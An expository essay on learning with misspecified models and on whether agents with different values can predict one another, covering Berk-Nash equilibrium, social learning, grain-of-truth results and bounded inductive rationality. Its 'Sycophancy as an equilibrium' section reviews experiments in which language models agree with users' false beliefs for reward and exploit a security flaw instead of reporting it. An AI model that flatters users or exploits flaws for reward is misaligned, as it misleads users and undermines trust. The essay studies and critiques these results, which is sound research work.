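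Nash equilibrium has the same first condition but requires beliefs to be correct, whereas Berk-Nash equilibrium requires only that they be the best the agent's model allows. Actions the agent never takes have no weight in K, so experience does not correct beliefs about them. Esponda and Pouzo prove that every game with finitely many actions and outcomes has at least one Berk-Nash equilibrium, though it may require the agent to randomize among several actions. They also prove that if an agent's behaviour settles down, it does so at one of these equilibria.

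Suppose an agent builds one project a year, either a road or a park, in different neighbourhoods of a region. Its only evidence is a count of the nearby households that use the new project each week, and it reads use as approval. It also places tastes on a single scale, so that if a share w of households approves of roads, the other 1 − w approves of parks. In fact, 80% of households use a new road and 70% use a new park. If roads make up a share r of its past projects, the value of w that fits best is

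w = 0.8r + 0.3(1 − r)

The agent builds another road whenever w is above 0.5, which happens when r is above 0.4. An agent that has built only roads concludes that 80% of households approve of them and builds more. An agent that has built only parks puts w at 0.3 and keeps building parks. Both patterns are Berk-Nash equilibria, although the residents value the road at −0.8 and the park at 3.4.

The road builder expects 80% of households to use each road, and 80% do, so it finds nothing odd in its data. A household kept awake by the traffic still drives on the road once it is built, and the agent counts each trip in the road's favour. It will not learn from traffic counts that residents mind the noise, however many years it collects them.

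A single experiment makes little difference. If the agent builds a park after nine roads and 70% of households use it, its estimate of w falls only from 0.8 to 0.75. It would have to build 14 parks before its estimate fell below 0.5. This agrees with a general result in Esponda and Pouzo's review. If the same action is uniquely best under every best-fitting belief, an agent that starts close to those beliefs will very probably settle on that action, even if it is willing to experiment to learn.

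Suppose this agent replaced its single scale with a separate estimate for each kind of project. With some experience of both, it would correctly learn that 80% of households use roads and 70% use parks, but it would keep building roads because it would still treat use as approval. Esponda and Pouzo's basic model assumes that players observe their own payoffs, but an agent that plans for other people doesn't observe those people's payoffs. It needs other evidence, such as complaints, votes or the human's actions in an assistance game, and a model that can interpret that evidence.

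### Learning that makes things worse

An agent can even start with the right view of people's values and lose it through experience. Esponda and Pouzo's review includes a model of an overconfident worker, based on research by Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), that applies equally well to a planner. Suppose residents' enjoyment of a park is

(planner's skill + spending) × residents' interest in parks

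plus some noise, and that spending costs half its square. The true skill and the true interest are both 1, but the planner is sure that its skill is 2. It begins with the correct view of residents' interest and spends 1, which is the best amount. It expects an enjoyment of 3 and gets 2. Since it never doubts its skill, it concludes that residents care less about parks than it thought, and it spends less. The results disappoint it again, and the process ends with spending and estimated interest both at about 0.62. The net benefit has fallen from 1.50 to 1.43. The loss is small here, but every step of learning took the planner further from the truth.

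Other misspecified agents never settle on one action. In an example that goes back to the economist Yaw Nyarko, a monopolist can charge 2 or 10 and would sell 34 units at the lower price and 2 at the higher. The seller believes that sales fall in a straight line as the price rises, but considers only lines too flat to fit both sales figures. After a long period at the low price, the best-fitting line predicts sales of 10 at the high price and revenue of 100, compared with the 68 the seller is earning, so the seller raises the price and sells only 2 units. A long period at the high price would make the low one look better again. In the only equilibrium, the seller mixes the two prices, charging the low one in 35 periods out of 36.

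A wrong model can also be harmless. Esponda and Pouzo describe a worker who believes the tax rate is constant, when the rate on each extra unit of income actually rises with income. Suppose the worker models tax as a fixed amount plus a constant share of income, and random variation in income follows a normal distribution. The best-fitting rate then equals the true rate on an extra unit of income, averaged over that variation at the worker's current effort, so the worker chooses the right amount of effort. If the model leaves out the fixed amount, the best-fitting rate is the average share of income paid in tax, which is lower than the rate on extra income, so the worker works too much.

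Because behaviour may not settle, it helps to know which actions could persist. In *Berk-Nash Rationalizability*, Esponda and Pouzo (2025) define the largest set of actions in which each is the best under some belief that fits the results of actions in the set. A researcher can find this *rationalizable* set by starting with all actions, discarding any that are not the best under such a belief, and repeating with those that remain. The set includes every action that the agent keeps returning to, so if it contains only one action, behaviour must converge to that action.

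In the example above, both roads and parks remain in the set. If only 40% of households used new roads, the agent's estimate of w would lie between 0.3 and 0.4 whatever it had built before. Roads would then drop out of the set, and the agent would eventually stop building them.

### Sycophancy as an equilibrium

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, apply this theory to *sycophancy*, the tendency of AI systems to agree with users who are wrong. Their agent can agree with a user's false statement or correct it. Agreement earns a reward of 1 with probability p_S and honesty with probability p_H, and otherwise the reward is 0. The agent's model has the same flaw as the road builder's. It assumes that if agreement is rewarded with probability θ, honesty is rewarded with probability 1 − θ, so it cannot represent a user who likes both or neither. The best-fitting θ is

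θ = (share of agreement) × p_S + (share of honesty) × (1 − p_H)

and the agent agrees when θ is above 0.5. The table compares it with an agent that knows both probabilities.

| Reward probabilities | Agent with the single scale | Agent that knows both probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty above 0.5, agreement below | Honest | Honest |
| Agreement above 0.5, honesty below | Sycophantic | Sycophantic |
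| Both above 0.5 | Either, depending on its past behaviour | Whichever earns more |
| Both below 0.5 | Switches between the two | Whichever earns more |

Rewarding honesty more often than agreement is therefore not enough to make this agent honest. Suppose honesty is rewarded 90% of the time and agreement 60%. An agent that has always agreed sets θ at 0.6 and goes on agreeing. The same happens whenever agreement makes up more than 80% of the agent's record. If honesty is rewarded 40% of the time and agreement 10%, a record of either one makes the other look better. Xu and colleagues apply the same equations to *hallucination*, in which a system confidently states falsehoods, by replacing agreement with fluency and honesty with accuracy.

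To test the predictions, Xu and colleagues gave six language models questions in which the user holds a false belief, such as that the earth is flat. The models ranged from GPT-4o mini to the 685-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. The researchers told each model to maximise a "User Satisfaction Score" and to look at its recent history to see what earned rewards. In each run, the model chose between AGREE and CORRECT 50 times, and each time it saw its last ten choices and their rewards. The researchers ran each of the 100 combinations in a grid of p_S and p_H values ten times, and measured behaviour in the last fifth of each run.

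The results matched the table. The typical rate of agreement was close to zero in all six models when only honesty was well rewarded, and close to 100% when only agreement was. When both were well rewarded, results varied widely from run to run. The models switched most often when both were poorly rewarded.

Xu and colleagues conclude that such failures are "structural necessities" caused by misspecified models. Their theorem shows what follows if an agent has this particular model, but the experiment doesn't show that language models have it. A simple learner with a separate estimate for each action could produce the same four patterns. Suppose it remembers ten steps, starts by assuming each action has an even chance of a reward, and always picks the action with the higher estimate. If both actions are often rewarded, it sticks with the first one it tries, because its estimate for that action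 soon rises above even. If both are rarely rewarded, its estimate for the action it is taking soon falls below its estimate for the other, so it keeps switching. This learner fails because it explores too little and forgets, even though its model can represent the true chances of reward.

The comparison in the table cannot separate these explanations, because the agent in the last column starts with the probabilities instead of learning them. A fairer test would show the models many results for both actions. If honesty is rewarded 90% of the time and agreement 60%, and the record contains 90 agreements and 10 corrections, a learner with separate estimates for each action should choose honesty. The agent with the single scale would estimate θ at 0.55 and choose agreement.

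The theory can also explain the clearest case of sycophancy without misspecification. When agreement earns more reward than honesty, even a perfectly informed reward-maximiser will agree. In the experiment, a model that agreed in order to raise its score was following its instructions.

A second experiment has a more serious weakness. The models played a game in which they could either report a security flaw for a certain 10 points or exploit it, gaining 100 points if undetected and losing 100 if caught. Exploiting the flaw has the higher expected score only if the risk of detection is below 45%. According to the theory, an agent that cannot believe the risk is above 45% will always exploit the flaw, and one that cannot believe it is below 45% never will, whatever happens in the game.

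Xu and colleagues created these limits with prompts. They told one version of each model that the risk was below 10% and that "you rarely update this belief, even after failures". This version exploited the flaw almost every time, even when the true risk approached 100%. Another version, told that the risk was above 90%, almost never did so, even when there was no risk. A third, told to keep its estimate between 10% and 60%, exploited the flaw less often as the risk rose but did not always stop when the risk passed 45%.

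The first two results show that the models followed instructions to hold a belief and disregard the evidence. They provide little information about whether training gives language models beliefs that evidence can't change. The experiments as a whole make it plausible that a history of rewards can lock a system into sycophancy, which matters to anyone who trains assistants on approval. Researchers could call such failures necessary only if they found the supposed limits in a system that hadn't been instructed to have them.

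Xu and colleagues recommend designing an agent's model so that the agent cannot hold beliefs that would justify harmful actions. In the road example, a designer could forbid any estimate of w above 0.4, and the agent would build only parks. But the designer would already need to know that residents are better off with parks, and the agent would keep building parks even in neighbourhoods that badly needed a road.

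### Learning from what other people choose

People and planning agents also learn by watching what others choose, but to interpret a choice, they must assume something about the chooser's values. Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2020), in *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning*, model people who receive some private information at the start and then repeatedly observe a few other people's actions, which depend on both beliefs and tastes. In this model, everyone eventually learns the truth if they all know how tastes are distributed in the population, but if they are even slightly wrong about this distribution, they can all become certain of the same false conclusion, whatever the truth is.

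A simplified example shows why. Suppose a new bus service has an unknown quality between −3 and 3, and residents ride it if its quality plus their own taste for buses is above zero. Tastes are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but residents think the mean is −0.05, so they slightly underestimate how much others like buses. If everyone believes the quality is 0, half ride. Residents expected only 48% to ride, so they conclude that the others must know something good about the service, and they raise their estimate of its quality to 0.05. More people then ride than the new estimate predicts, and the estimate rises by another 0.05. After twenty rounds it has risen by 1, and it keeps rising until everyone believes the quality is 3, the highest possible.

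Once people rely on each other's choices, the number of riders depends on what they believe about the bus rather than its true quality. A small misjudgement of other people's values then accumulates without limit, because nothing corrects the estimate.

By contrast, Bohren and Hauser (2021), in *Learning with Heterogeneous Misspecified Models*, find that people in their setting almost surely learn the truth if their models are approximately correct. Migrow (2023), in *Strategic Observational Learning*, attributes the difference between this result and Frick, Iijima and Ishii's to "decoupled learning", which is present in Frick, Iijima and Ishii's model and absent from Bohren and Hauser's. In the bus example, learning becomes decoupled when the estimate no longer depends on the quality of the service. If residents instead gave a tenth of the weight in each round to a new, accurate report on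 the service, their estimate would settle 0.45 above the true quality. Halving their error about other people's tastes would halve this gap, so a small misperception would do only limited harm.

Whether people correct a wrong belief also depends on the range of conclusions they consider possible. Bohren and Hauser's main model has two possible states of the world, while Frick, Iijima and Ishii's has a continuous range. If residents knew that the quality was either −1 or 1, and everyone believed it was −1, about 16% would ride. Residents would expect 15% at −1 and 83% at 1, so the small surprise would not change their minds. With a continuous range, some slightly higher quality always explains the surprise better.

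An agent that learns from residents' choices should check whether new choices still add information. If people move to a neighbourhood or sign a petition because others have, further choices may add very little evidence about what anyone values.

### Making hidden values visible

People can misjudge each other's values for years when everyone acts on the same mistaken belief about what others think. In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) studied a case of this in Saudi Arabia, where husbands at the time typically had the final say on whether their wives worked. They gathered about 500 young married men in Riyadh, in sessions with other men from the same area, and privately asked each man whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. About 87% said yes, but roughly three-quarters of the men underestimated how many others in their session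 had agreed.

The researchers then told a randomly chosen half of the men the true figure for their session. All the men could choose between a gift card and signing their wives up for a job-matching service. Of the men who were told the figure, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of the others. Three to five months later, 16% of the wives in the informed group had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% in the other group, and 6% had been to an interview, compared with 1%. The share who had such a job was only slightly higher in the informed group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

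The men's behaviour had hidden their values. If a man who supports women's work keeps his wife at home because he expects his neighbours to disapprove, the neighbours see one more household that seems to oppose it. An agent that inferred values from employment figures would have made the same mistake as the men, and more years of figures would have made it more confident in that mistake. Asking the men privately showed what they valued, apart from what they did under social pressure.

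Learning a single number changed some of the men's decisions because they already knew that other men might support women's work and had only misjudged how many did. Similar information would help a planning agent that has a variable for quiet but has set it too low. The road builder has no such variable, so if it received a survey in which 87% of residents objected to the noise, it could not record the result until someone changed its model.

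## Whether agents with different values can learn to predict one another

Another planning agent is harder to learn about than residents' liking for a park, because the agent is learning too, and its next action depends on what it has concluded from the first agent's behaviour. How much residents like the park does not change when a council revises its estimate. If the two agents want different things, each may also gain by doing something the other did not predict. Whether they can still learn to predict each other depends on which strategies each considers possible at the start and on how precisely each optimises.

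### A grain of truth

A *strategy* gives a player's action, or the probability of each action, after every possible history of the game. In a *Nash equilibrium*, players' beliefs about each other are correct, and each player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies.

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players can reach a Nash equilibrium, at least approximately, by learning. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) restates the conditions. The players repeat the same game indefinitely and see each other's past actions. Each knows its own payoffs but not the others'. Each starts with a prior over the strategies the others might follow, updates it by Bayes' rule and plays a best response to its current belief. The prior must contain a *grain of truth*, meaning it gives some probability,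 however small, to the strategies the others actually follow. For every ε above zero, play eventually resembles an *ε-Nash equilibrium*, in which no player could gain more than ε by changing strategy.

A Bayesian learner can learn to predict another agent even if its prior gives that agent's true strategy only a very small probability w, because wrong forecasts reduce its belief in the wrong hypotheses. The learner's forecasts give any history at least w times its true probability. The expected sum, over all rounds, of the Kullback-Leibler divergences between the true probabilities and the forecasts is therefore at most log(1/w). If w is one in a million, this bound is 13.8. In a game with two actions, each forecast that is wrong by ten percentage points or more adds at least 0.02 to the sum, so the learner makes at most about 690 such forecasts on average, however long the game lasts.

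This limits the number of bad forecasts but not when they happen. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example based on the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. A player always scores higher by defecting, but both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player considers only strategies that cooperate until a set round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. One of these strategies has no set round, so it never defects first. A player who will defect in round 1,000 then looks the same for 999 rounds as one who will never defect first.

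The grain of truth condition holds in this example because the best response to any belief about these strategies is another strategy of the same kind. Once either player defects, each expects the other to defect forever, so its best response is to defect too. Before that, the best plan is to cooperate until the other player seems likely enough to defect soon. The two players end up either cooperating forever or both defecting from some round on.

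### Why the condition is hard to meet

The example no longer works if the players also consider *tit for tat*, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last action. A player who thinks the opponent might be using it may do best to cooperate once more after a defection and give up if the opponent doesn't respond. That plan is neither tit for tat nor one of the original strategies, so neither player's prior gives it any probability. Leike and colleagues call this typical, since an agent that can work out the best response to everything it considers usually has to be more powerful than anything it considers. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that set.

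The economist John Nachbar showed why it is difficult for agents with different values to learn to predict one another. His argument is easiest to follow in *matching pennies*, a game in which two players each show heads or tails. Player A wins if the coins match, and player B wins if they differ. Two councils play the same game if each picks Saturday or Sunday for its weekly market, and one wants the same day as the other to share its crowds, while the other wants a different day to have the roads to itself.

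Suppose that A and B consider the same set of strategies, that each can learn to predict any strategy in it, and that A's best response is a strategy in the set that never randomises. A reasonably varied set also contains A's strategy with heads and tails swapped. If B follows the swapped version, B shows the opposite of A's coin in every round and A always loses. But A can learn to predict every strategy in the set, so A should learn to predict this one and start winning. A's strategy therefore cannot be a best response.

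Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, proved that in many repeated games, players who optimise on beliefs with this kind of variety will each choose a strategy that the opponent was certain they would not use. Nachbar's *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2003), which appeared in its final form in 2005, generalises the result. For a large class of games, no beliefs satisfy all of the following conditions:

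- each player can learn to predict every strategy it considers possible
- the set of strategies is varied enough to include simple changes to its members, such as swapping two actions
- the set contains a best response, or nearly one, to each player's beliefs

Players can fail to predict each other when they rely on a common assumption about opponents. In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Foster and Young (2001) consider players who each believe that the other is tossing a coin with a fixed bias. Suppose both begin by treating every bias as equally likely, care only about the current round's payoff, and show heads when they forecast a 50% chance of heads. In the first ten rounds, A shows heads three times and then tails seven times. B shows heads once, tails five times and then heads four times. Before round ten, A thinks there is a 45% chance that B will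 show heads, and B thinks there is a 36% chance that A will, although B is certain to show heads and A is certain to show tails.

Each player's prior assumes that the other is tossing a coin, so neither considers that the other is following a rule. The runs of heads and tails get longer, and each player becomes more confident in its beliefs about the other's coin, although the other isn't tossing one. But over the whole game, each player's share of heads approaches one half, the equilibrium share. An observer who looked only at averages would conclude that the players had learned to play the equilibrium.

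Nachbar's conditions may be stricter than learning requires. Norman (2022) argues in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* that players need to be able to learn only the optimal strategies, not every strategy they consider possible. This weaker condition is consistent in many of the games that Nachbar's result covers, including coordination games, in which players gain by choosing compatible actions. Two councils that both want to hold their markets on the same day could therefore be more likely to learn to predict each other than two that disagree about sharing a day.

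### Opponents with unknown tastes

Nachbar's results concern what players believe about each other's strategies. Foster and Young found an obstacle to prediction that remains whatever players believe and however they learn, if they do not know exactly what their opponents value.

If the loser in matching pennies pays the winner a dollar, and both players value money in proportion to the amount, the only equilibrium is for both to show heads half the time. Each player can then predict the other, in the sense of knowing the right probabilities. In Foster and Young's version, the prizes are snacks, and neither player knows how much the other likes each one. B buys A an ice cream cone if both show heads and a milk shake if both show tails. A buys B a coke if A shows heads and B shows tails, and a bag of chips if A shows tails and B shows heads.

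Suppose that B values the chips at 1.04 and the coke at 0.98, and that buying the cone is worth −1.02 to B and buying the shake −0.99. If B thinks A will show heads with probability p, then

heads is worth −1.02p + 1.04(1 − p) = 1.04 − 2.06p

tails is worth 0.98p − 0.99(1 − p) = 1.97p − 0.99

Heads and tails are worth the same to B only when p is 2.03/4.03, or about 0.5037. At any other forecast, a strictly rational B always shows the side worth more. For example, if B thinks A is equally likely to show either side, heads is worth 0.010 and tails −0.005, so B always shows heads.

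After ten rounds the game can have gone in 4¹⁰, or about a million, different ways, and B's learning rule produces one forecast for each. B's indifference point depends on B's tastes, which could have taken any value in a continuous range, and the learning rule does not depend on those tastes. The probability that the indifference point exactly matches one of the million forecasts is therefore zero. The same is true for A and for every later round, so with probability one neither player ever randomises.

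But two players who never randomise cannot both make good forecasts in this game. If A is certain to show heads and B knows it, B shows tails. If A knows that, A shows tails too, which contradicts B's forecast of heads. So in every round, at least one player forecasts badly. Foster and Young credit the economist James Jordan with this kind of argument for players who care only about the current round.

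Their own theorem extends the result to players who care about the future. It covers games made by adding small random changes to the payoffs of a two-player game in which the players' interests are opposed and every equilibrium requires randomising over all the actions. A player learns to predict if the average squared error of its forecasts tends to zero, which allows occasional bad forecasts. For almost all payoffs, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict, and play never comes close to a Nash equilibrium.

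Foster and Young's proof starts from the assumption that both players forecast well for many rounds in a row. Each could get about zero by tossing a fair coin, and their payoffs add up to about zero, so neither can expect much more. If one strongly favoured heads, the other would predict this and win more than about zero. Both must therefore randomise in each of these rounds. A rational player randomises for that long only if showing heads every time and showing tails every time are worth exactly the same to it, counting the best continuation after each. They show that when the stretch is long enough, this happens only for a set of payoffs with probability zero.

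An agent can know how values are distributed in a population and still fail to predict what one member will do. For example, a player might correctly predict that half of all possible opponents would show heads in the next round but be badly wrong about its actual opponent, who is certain to show tails. A planning agent that has learned only the distribution of values in a city faces a similar problem when it deals with a single resident whose interests conflict with its own.

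The theorem depends heavily on strict optimisation. B gives up 0.015 if it shows tails when its forecast is even, and the proof assumes that it never does. The argument does not apply to players who follow the Boltzmann rule, as in models of quantal response, because they randomise between almost equally good options. Opposed interests matter too. When the errors in the payoffs follow a normal distribution, which has no upper limit, Foster and Young extend the result to every finite game, but only with positive probability. In a game where the players mostly agree, that probability may be tiny, because it comes from the chance that large errors turn the game into one like matching pennies.

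### An oracle that answers questions about itself

If players A and B try to predict each other by running each other's programs, A's program simulates B's, which simulates A's, and so on, so neither finishes. Leike and colleagues avoid this by giving every player access to a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "Does this program output 1 with a probability above p?" The programs in these questions may themselves consult the oracle.

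A program could ask the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with a probability above one half, and then do the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would output 0, and if it always answered no, the program would output 1, so either fixed answer would be false. A reflective oracle avoids this contradiction by answering yes or no at random with equal probability. The program then outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, and in that case the definition allows the oracle to give either answer.

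The oracle also lets a player find its best response. Suppose a player calculates that heads is worth 0.7 and tails 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. It writes a program that outputs 1 with probability (0.7 − 0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.6 and asks the oracle whether this probability is above one half. The answer is yes, so the player shows heads. If heads and tails were worth the same, the probability would be one half, the oracle could answer at random, and the player would randomise as well. A program with the oracle can therefore play the best response.

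The set of such strategies includes every strategy that an ordinary program can carry out. It also includes a suitable mixture of all its members, which a player can use as its prior, and the best response to that prior. Players who start with this prior therefore assign some probability to each other's actual strategies, which solves the grain of truth problem.

Wyeth and colleagues explain how this is compatible with the earlier impossibility results. To cover randomised strategies as well as deterministic ones, Nachbar's theorem also requires that for every randomised strategy in the set, there is a deterministic one that always picks an action to which the randomised strategy gives a reasonable probability. The oracle's set breaks this condition because it contains a strategy that, in round t, queries the oracle for what the t-th program on a list of all programs would do and then does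 something else. Every deterministic strategy in the set corresponds to some program on the list, so each disagrees with this strategy in at least one round.

Foster and Young's theorem does not apply because it allows any real numbers as payoffs. There are only countably many programs, so payoffs that a program can compute have probability zero under Foster and Young's assumptions. The oracle also influences the players' forecasts enough to make two options worth exactly the same, so that the players randomise. Computable payoffs are a reasonable assumption for software agents. Exact ties are harder to justify, because an agent that could only approximate the oracle's answers would have only approximate ties, and a strict optimiser would then stop randomising.

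The 2016 paper also covers players who do not know what game they are playing, and its results for Bayesian players are negative. In one example, A repeats the cycle heads, heads, tails, and B always shows heads. A wins two thirds of the rounds and B wins one third. Either could win every round by adapting to the other, but each starts out strongly believing that leaving its routine would bring zero reward forever. Since the routine earns some reward, neither leaves it, so neither finds out that its belief is false. The road builder in a Berk-Nash equilibrium was stuck for a similar reason, although it had a misspecified model and these players have a grain of truth.

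Leike and colleagues avoid the trap with *Thompson sampling*. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that hypothesis over a long stretch, and then picks again. This makes the agent try actions that a strict Bayesian might avoid forever. If all the players do this, the probability that each one is playing within ε of a best response approaches one. They typically do not learn what would have happened after moves nobody made.

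The earlier paper stated that ordinary Bayesian players with the oracle would converge in a known repeated game, but it did not construct the set of strategies or prove that Kalai and Lehrer's conditions hold. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the original three researchers, do both and show that players need not know that the others are Bayesian. They also apply the construction to an agent that predicts its own future actions instead of planning them.

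Both papers describe the oracle as *limit-computable*, meaning a program can produce a series of guesses that converges to the right answer but can never determine how close they are. The program in the 2016 paper builds the oracle one question at a time. It assigns provisional answers to the first k questions, checks them for contradictions by running each program for k steps, and goes back to change earlier answers when it can't extend them. It revises its answer to each question only finitely many times, but nobody can say when the last revision will come. The search is also enormous, since there are about 10³⁰ ways to assign answers to just the first ten questions.

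Even a player with a perfect oracle would not know when its forecasts had become reliable, because the convergence theorems do not bound how long convergence takes. The players must also all use the same oracle, although more than one is possible. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for people but suggest that it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. Agents with different values may share neither a culture nor a mind.

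### Following advice that keeps its promises

An agent doesn't need to forecast the other player's actions if it learns which ways of acting bring high rewards. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) defines rationality in terms of such learning for agents that cannot work out every consequence of what they know. Suppose an agent can choose between a certain reward of 0.6 and a bet whose reward is the 10¹⁰⁰-th binary digit of π (0 or 1). Under standard theory, the agent should calculate the digit, which is probably infeasible. A sensible agent treats the digit as a coin toss and takes the 0.6.

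Their agent faces a series of decisions. Each time, it chooses an option, estimates the reward it will get, and then sees the actual reward, a number from 0 to 1. It never sees what the other options would have paid. It also has a list of *hypotheses*, which are programs that recommend an option and promise a reward. The list might contain every program that runs within a certain time limit. A *boundedly rational inductive agent* meets two requirements:

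- **No overestimation.** In the long run, the agent's estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. Its record, the sum of (reward − promise) over those tests, must fall without limit across the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

Each requirement is weak by itself. An agent could avoid overestimation by always estimating zero, but then almost any hypothesis would promise more, and the agent would have to show that each of these hypotheses delivers less than it promises.

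Suppose residents rate every new project, giving roads 0.3 and parks 0.7, and an agent has built only roads and estimates 0.3. One hypothesis recommends parks and predicts a rating of at least 0.6. That is always higher than the agent's estimate, so the agent must test the hypothesis. Each test yields 0.7, which is 0.1 above that minimum and raises the hypothesis's record by 0.1, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often. From some point on, the agent's estimate must be at least 0.6. To avoid overestimation, its average rating must also be at least 0.6, so parks must make up at least three quarters of its projects. Further hypotheses that predict at least 0.69 or 0.699 push that share toward 100%.

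This agent doesn't get stuck as the road builder did, because it has to keep testing alternatives. But if it were rewarded for household use instead of residents' ratings, it would still settle on roads.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such agents exist by constructing one that runs an auction among its hypotheses. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its wealth. The agent follows the winner, which pays its bid and receives the reward. A hypothesis that promises too much therefore loses wealth until it can no longer win. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance each round, and these allowances add up without limit, so even a discredited hypothesis is eventually tested again. Running the auction takes only slightly more time than running the hypotheses.

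If the list contains every program that runs within a time limit, and the agent keeps facing real choices with estimates below 1, the agent cannot run within that limit. This resembles the grain of truth problem, since the agent is again more complex than any hypothesis it considers. The problem is less serious here because the hypotheses are advice about what to do and don't have to describe the other player.

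If some option always yields at least a certain reward, and the agent can efficiently identify the option and the amount, the agent is guaranteed to receive at least that much on average in the long run. When no program with the agent's resources can predict an option's rewards, the agent is also guaranteed to learn to receive at least their average. It will therefore treat distant digits of π as coin tosses if they really are that hard to predict.

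The guarantees also hold when the environment contains a prediction of the agent. Suppose one option gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that knew all the consequences of its own program would know which option it was going to choose and would prefer the other, which is a contradiction. The inductive agent learns that taking the second option always gives 0, and settles on the first.

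All of these guarantees hold only in the limit, and the wait can be very long. One allowance that Oesterheld and colleagues suggest gives the i-th hypothesis on the list 1/(n × i²) in round n. Suppose a hypothesis that recommends roads keeps bidding 0.3, and the one that recommends parks starts with nothing. If the parks hypothesis is fifth on the list, it needs about 1,000 rounds to save 0.3. If it is tenth, it needs about six trillion. Another allowance could shorten the wait, but the theorem puts no upper bound on it.

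### What two such agents can settle on

When two of these agents play a game against each other, their long-run behaviour can take many forms. Oesterheld and colleagues characterise these forms using each player's *maximin* payoff, the most it can guarantee itself with a single fixed action, whatever the other player does. Their *folk theorem* shows that for any long-run mix of outcomes that gives both players more than their maximin payoffs, some pair of boundedly rational inductive agents will settle arbitrarily close to that mix. It also shows that no such agent earns less than its maximin payoff in the long run, as long as its list of hypotheses includes some very simple ones.

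In a prisoner's dilemma, suppose mutual cooperation pays each player 0.7 and mutual defection pays each 0.3, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 1 and leaves the cooperator with 0. The maximin payoff is 0.3, because a player who always defects gets at least that. The theorem then allows all of these patterns:

| Long-run pattern | First player's average | Second player's average |
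|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Both defect 95% of the time and cooperate 5% | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Both cooperate 45% of the time, and only the first defects 55% | 0.865 | 0.315 |

Oesterheld and colleagues regard the top row as a strength of the theory, because many other learning rules, including fictitious play, always end in mutual defection. Folk theorems for repeated games usually explain cooperation by the threat of later punishment, but the theory's agents consider only the current round's reward.

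Which row the agents reach can depend on details that the criterion leaves open, such as when they run their tests. Suppose both agents usually cooperate, and both have a hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises a reward of 0.9. If they always test it in the same rounds, each test yields a reward of only 0.3, and both can go on cooperating. If the first agent tests it while the second is cooperating, the test yields a reward of 1, which is more than promised. If this continues, the first agent can no longer reject the hypothesis.

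Someone who knows only that two agents meet the criterion therefore cannot tell whether they will cooperate, waste most of what they could gain, or settle into a pattern in which one exploits the other. The first part of the theorem shows that each of these outcomes is possible for some pair of agents, but not that any of them is likely. Only the second part applies to every such agent, and the maximin payoff it guarantees can be very low.

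In matching pennies, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the payoff a player can guarantee with a fixed choice is zero, because either heads or tails can lose every time. The folk theorem therefore allows one of the two councils to get the market day it wants in 99% of weeks, although the other could get its way half the time by tossing a fair coin. An agent that can randomize in a way its opponent cannot predict could meet the stricter standard of doing about as well in the long run as the best hypothesis on its list. Oesterheld and colleagues do not require this, partly because meeting that standard can lower the agent's actual rewards. They leave open whether their agents' action frequencies converge to an equilibrium. Convergence would rule out some of the patterns that the folk theorem allows.

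## How much is lost when limited planners with different values meet

Learning to predict another agent takes many rounds, so agents that meet only once have to act on the beliefs they already have. Suppose two agents reach a narrow bridge from opposite ends at the same moment, and each can go or wait. For the planning agent, going is worth 4 if the other agent waits and −10 if both go, and waiting is worth 0. If the other agent waits with probability q, the expected value of going is 4q − 10(1 − q), or 14q − 10, so going is better than waiting only when q is above about 0.71.

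The planner believes that the other agent prefers waiting by 2 points and that it chooses by the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. The planner therefore expects the other agent to wait 88% of the time and decides to go.

| The other agent | Chance that it waits | Value of going |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers waiting by 2 points, β = 1 (the planner's belief) | 88% | 2.3 |
| Prefers waiting by 0.5 points, β = 1 | 62% | −1.3 |
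| Prefers waiting by 2 points, β = 0.3 | 65% | −1.0 |

Being wrong about the other agent's values leads the planner to the same bad act as being wrong about that agent's reliability (β), with a planning loss of 1.3 or 1.0. The other agent's behaviour depends only on the product of β and its preference, so the planner should go only if that product is above about 0.92. A planner that had counted how often the other agent waits at bridges would not need to know which of its two beliefs was wrong.

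The planner would need to know the other agent's preference and β once the stakes changed. Suppose the other agent is carrying a fragile load, which adds 1 point to its preference for waiting. If it previously preferred waiting by 0.5 points with β = 1, it now waits 82% of the time and the planner should go. If it previously preferred waiting by 2 points with β = 0.3, it now waits 71.1% of the time, just below the threshold, and the planner should wait.

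### Noisy players who expect noise

The other agent's preference may depend on what it expects the planner to do. Suppose two agents face the same payoffs. The one that expects the planner to wait 57% of the time prefers waiting by 2 points, while the one that expects 68% prefers it by only 0.5. A planner that knows the other agent's payoffs and β exactly can still lose 1.3 points if it misjudges that agent's expectation by 11 percentage points.

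McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, require these expectations to be correct. In a *quantal response equilibrium*, every player chooses noisily, knows that the others do too, and predicts the probabilities of their actions accurately. In the most common version, each player i follows the Boltzmann rule:

p_i(a) ∝ exp(β × U_i(a, p₋ᵢ))

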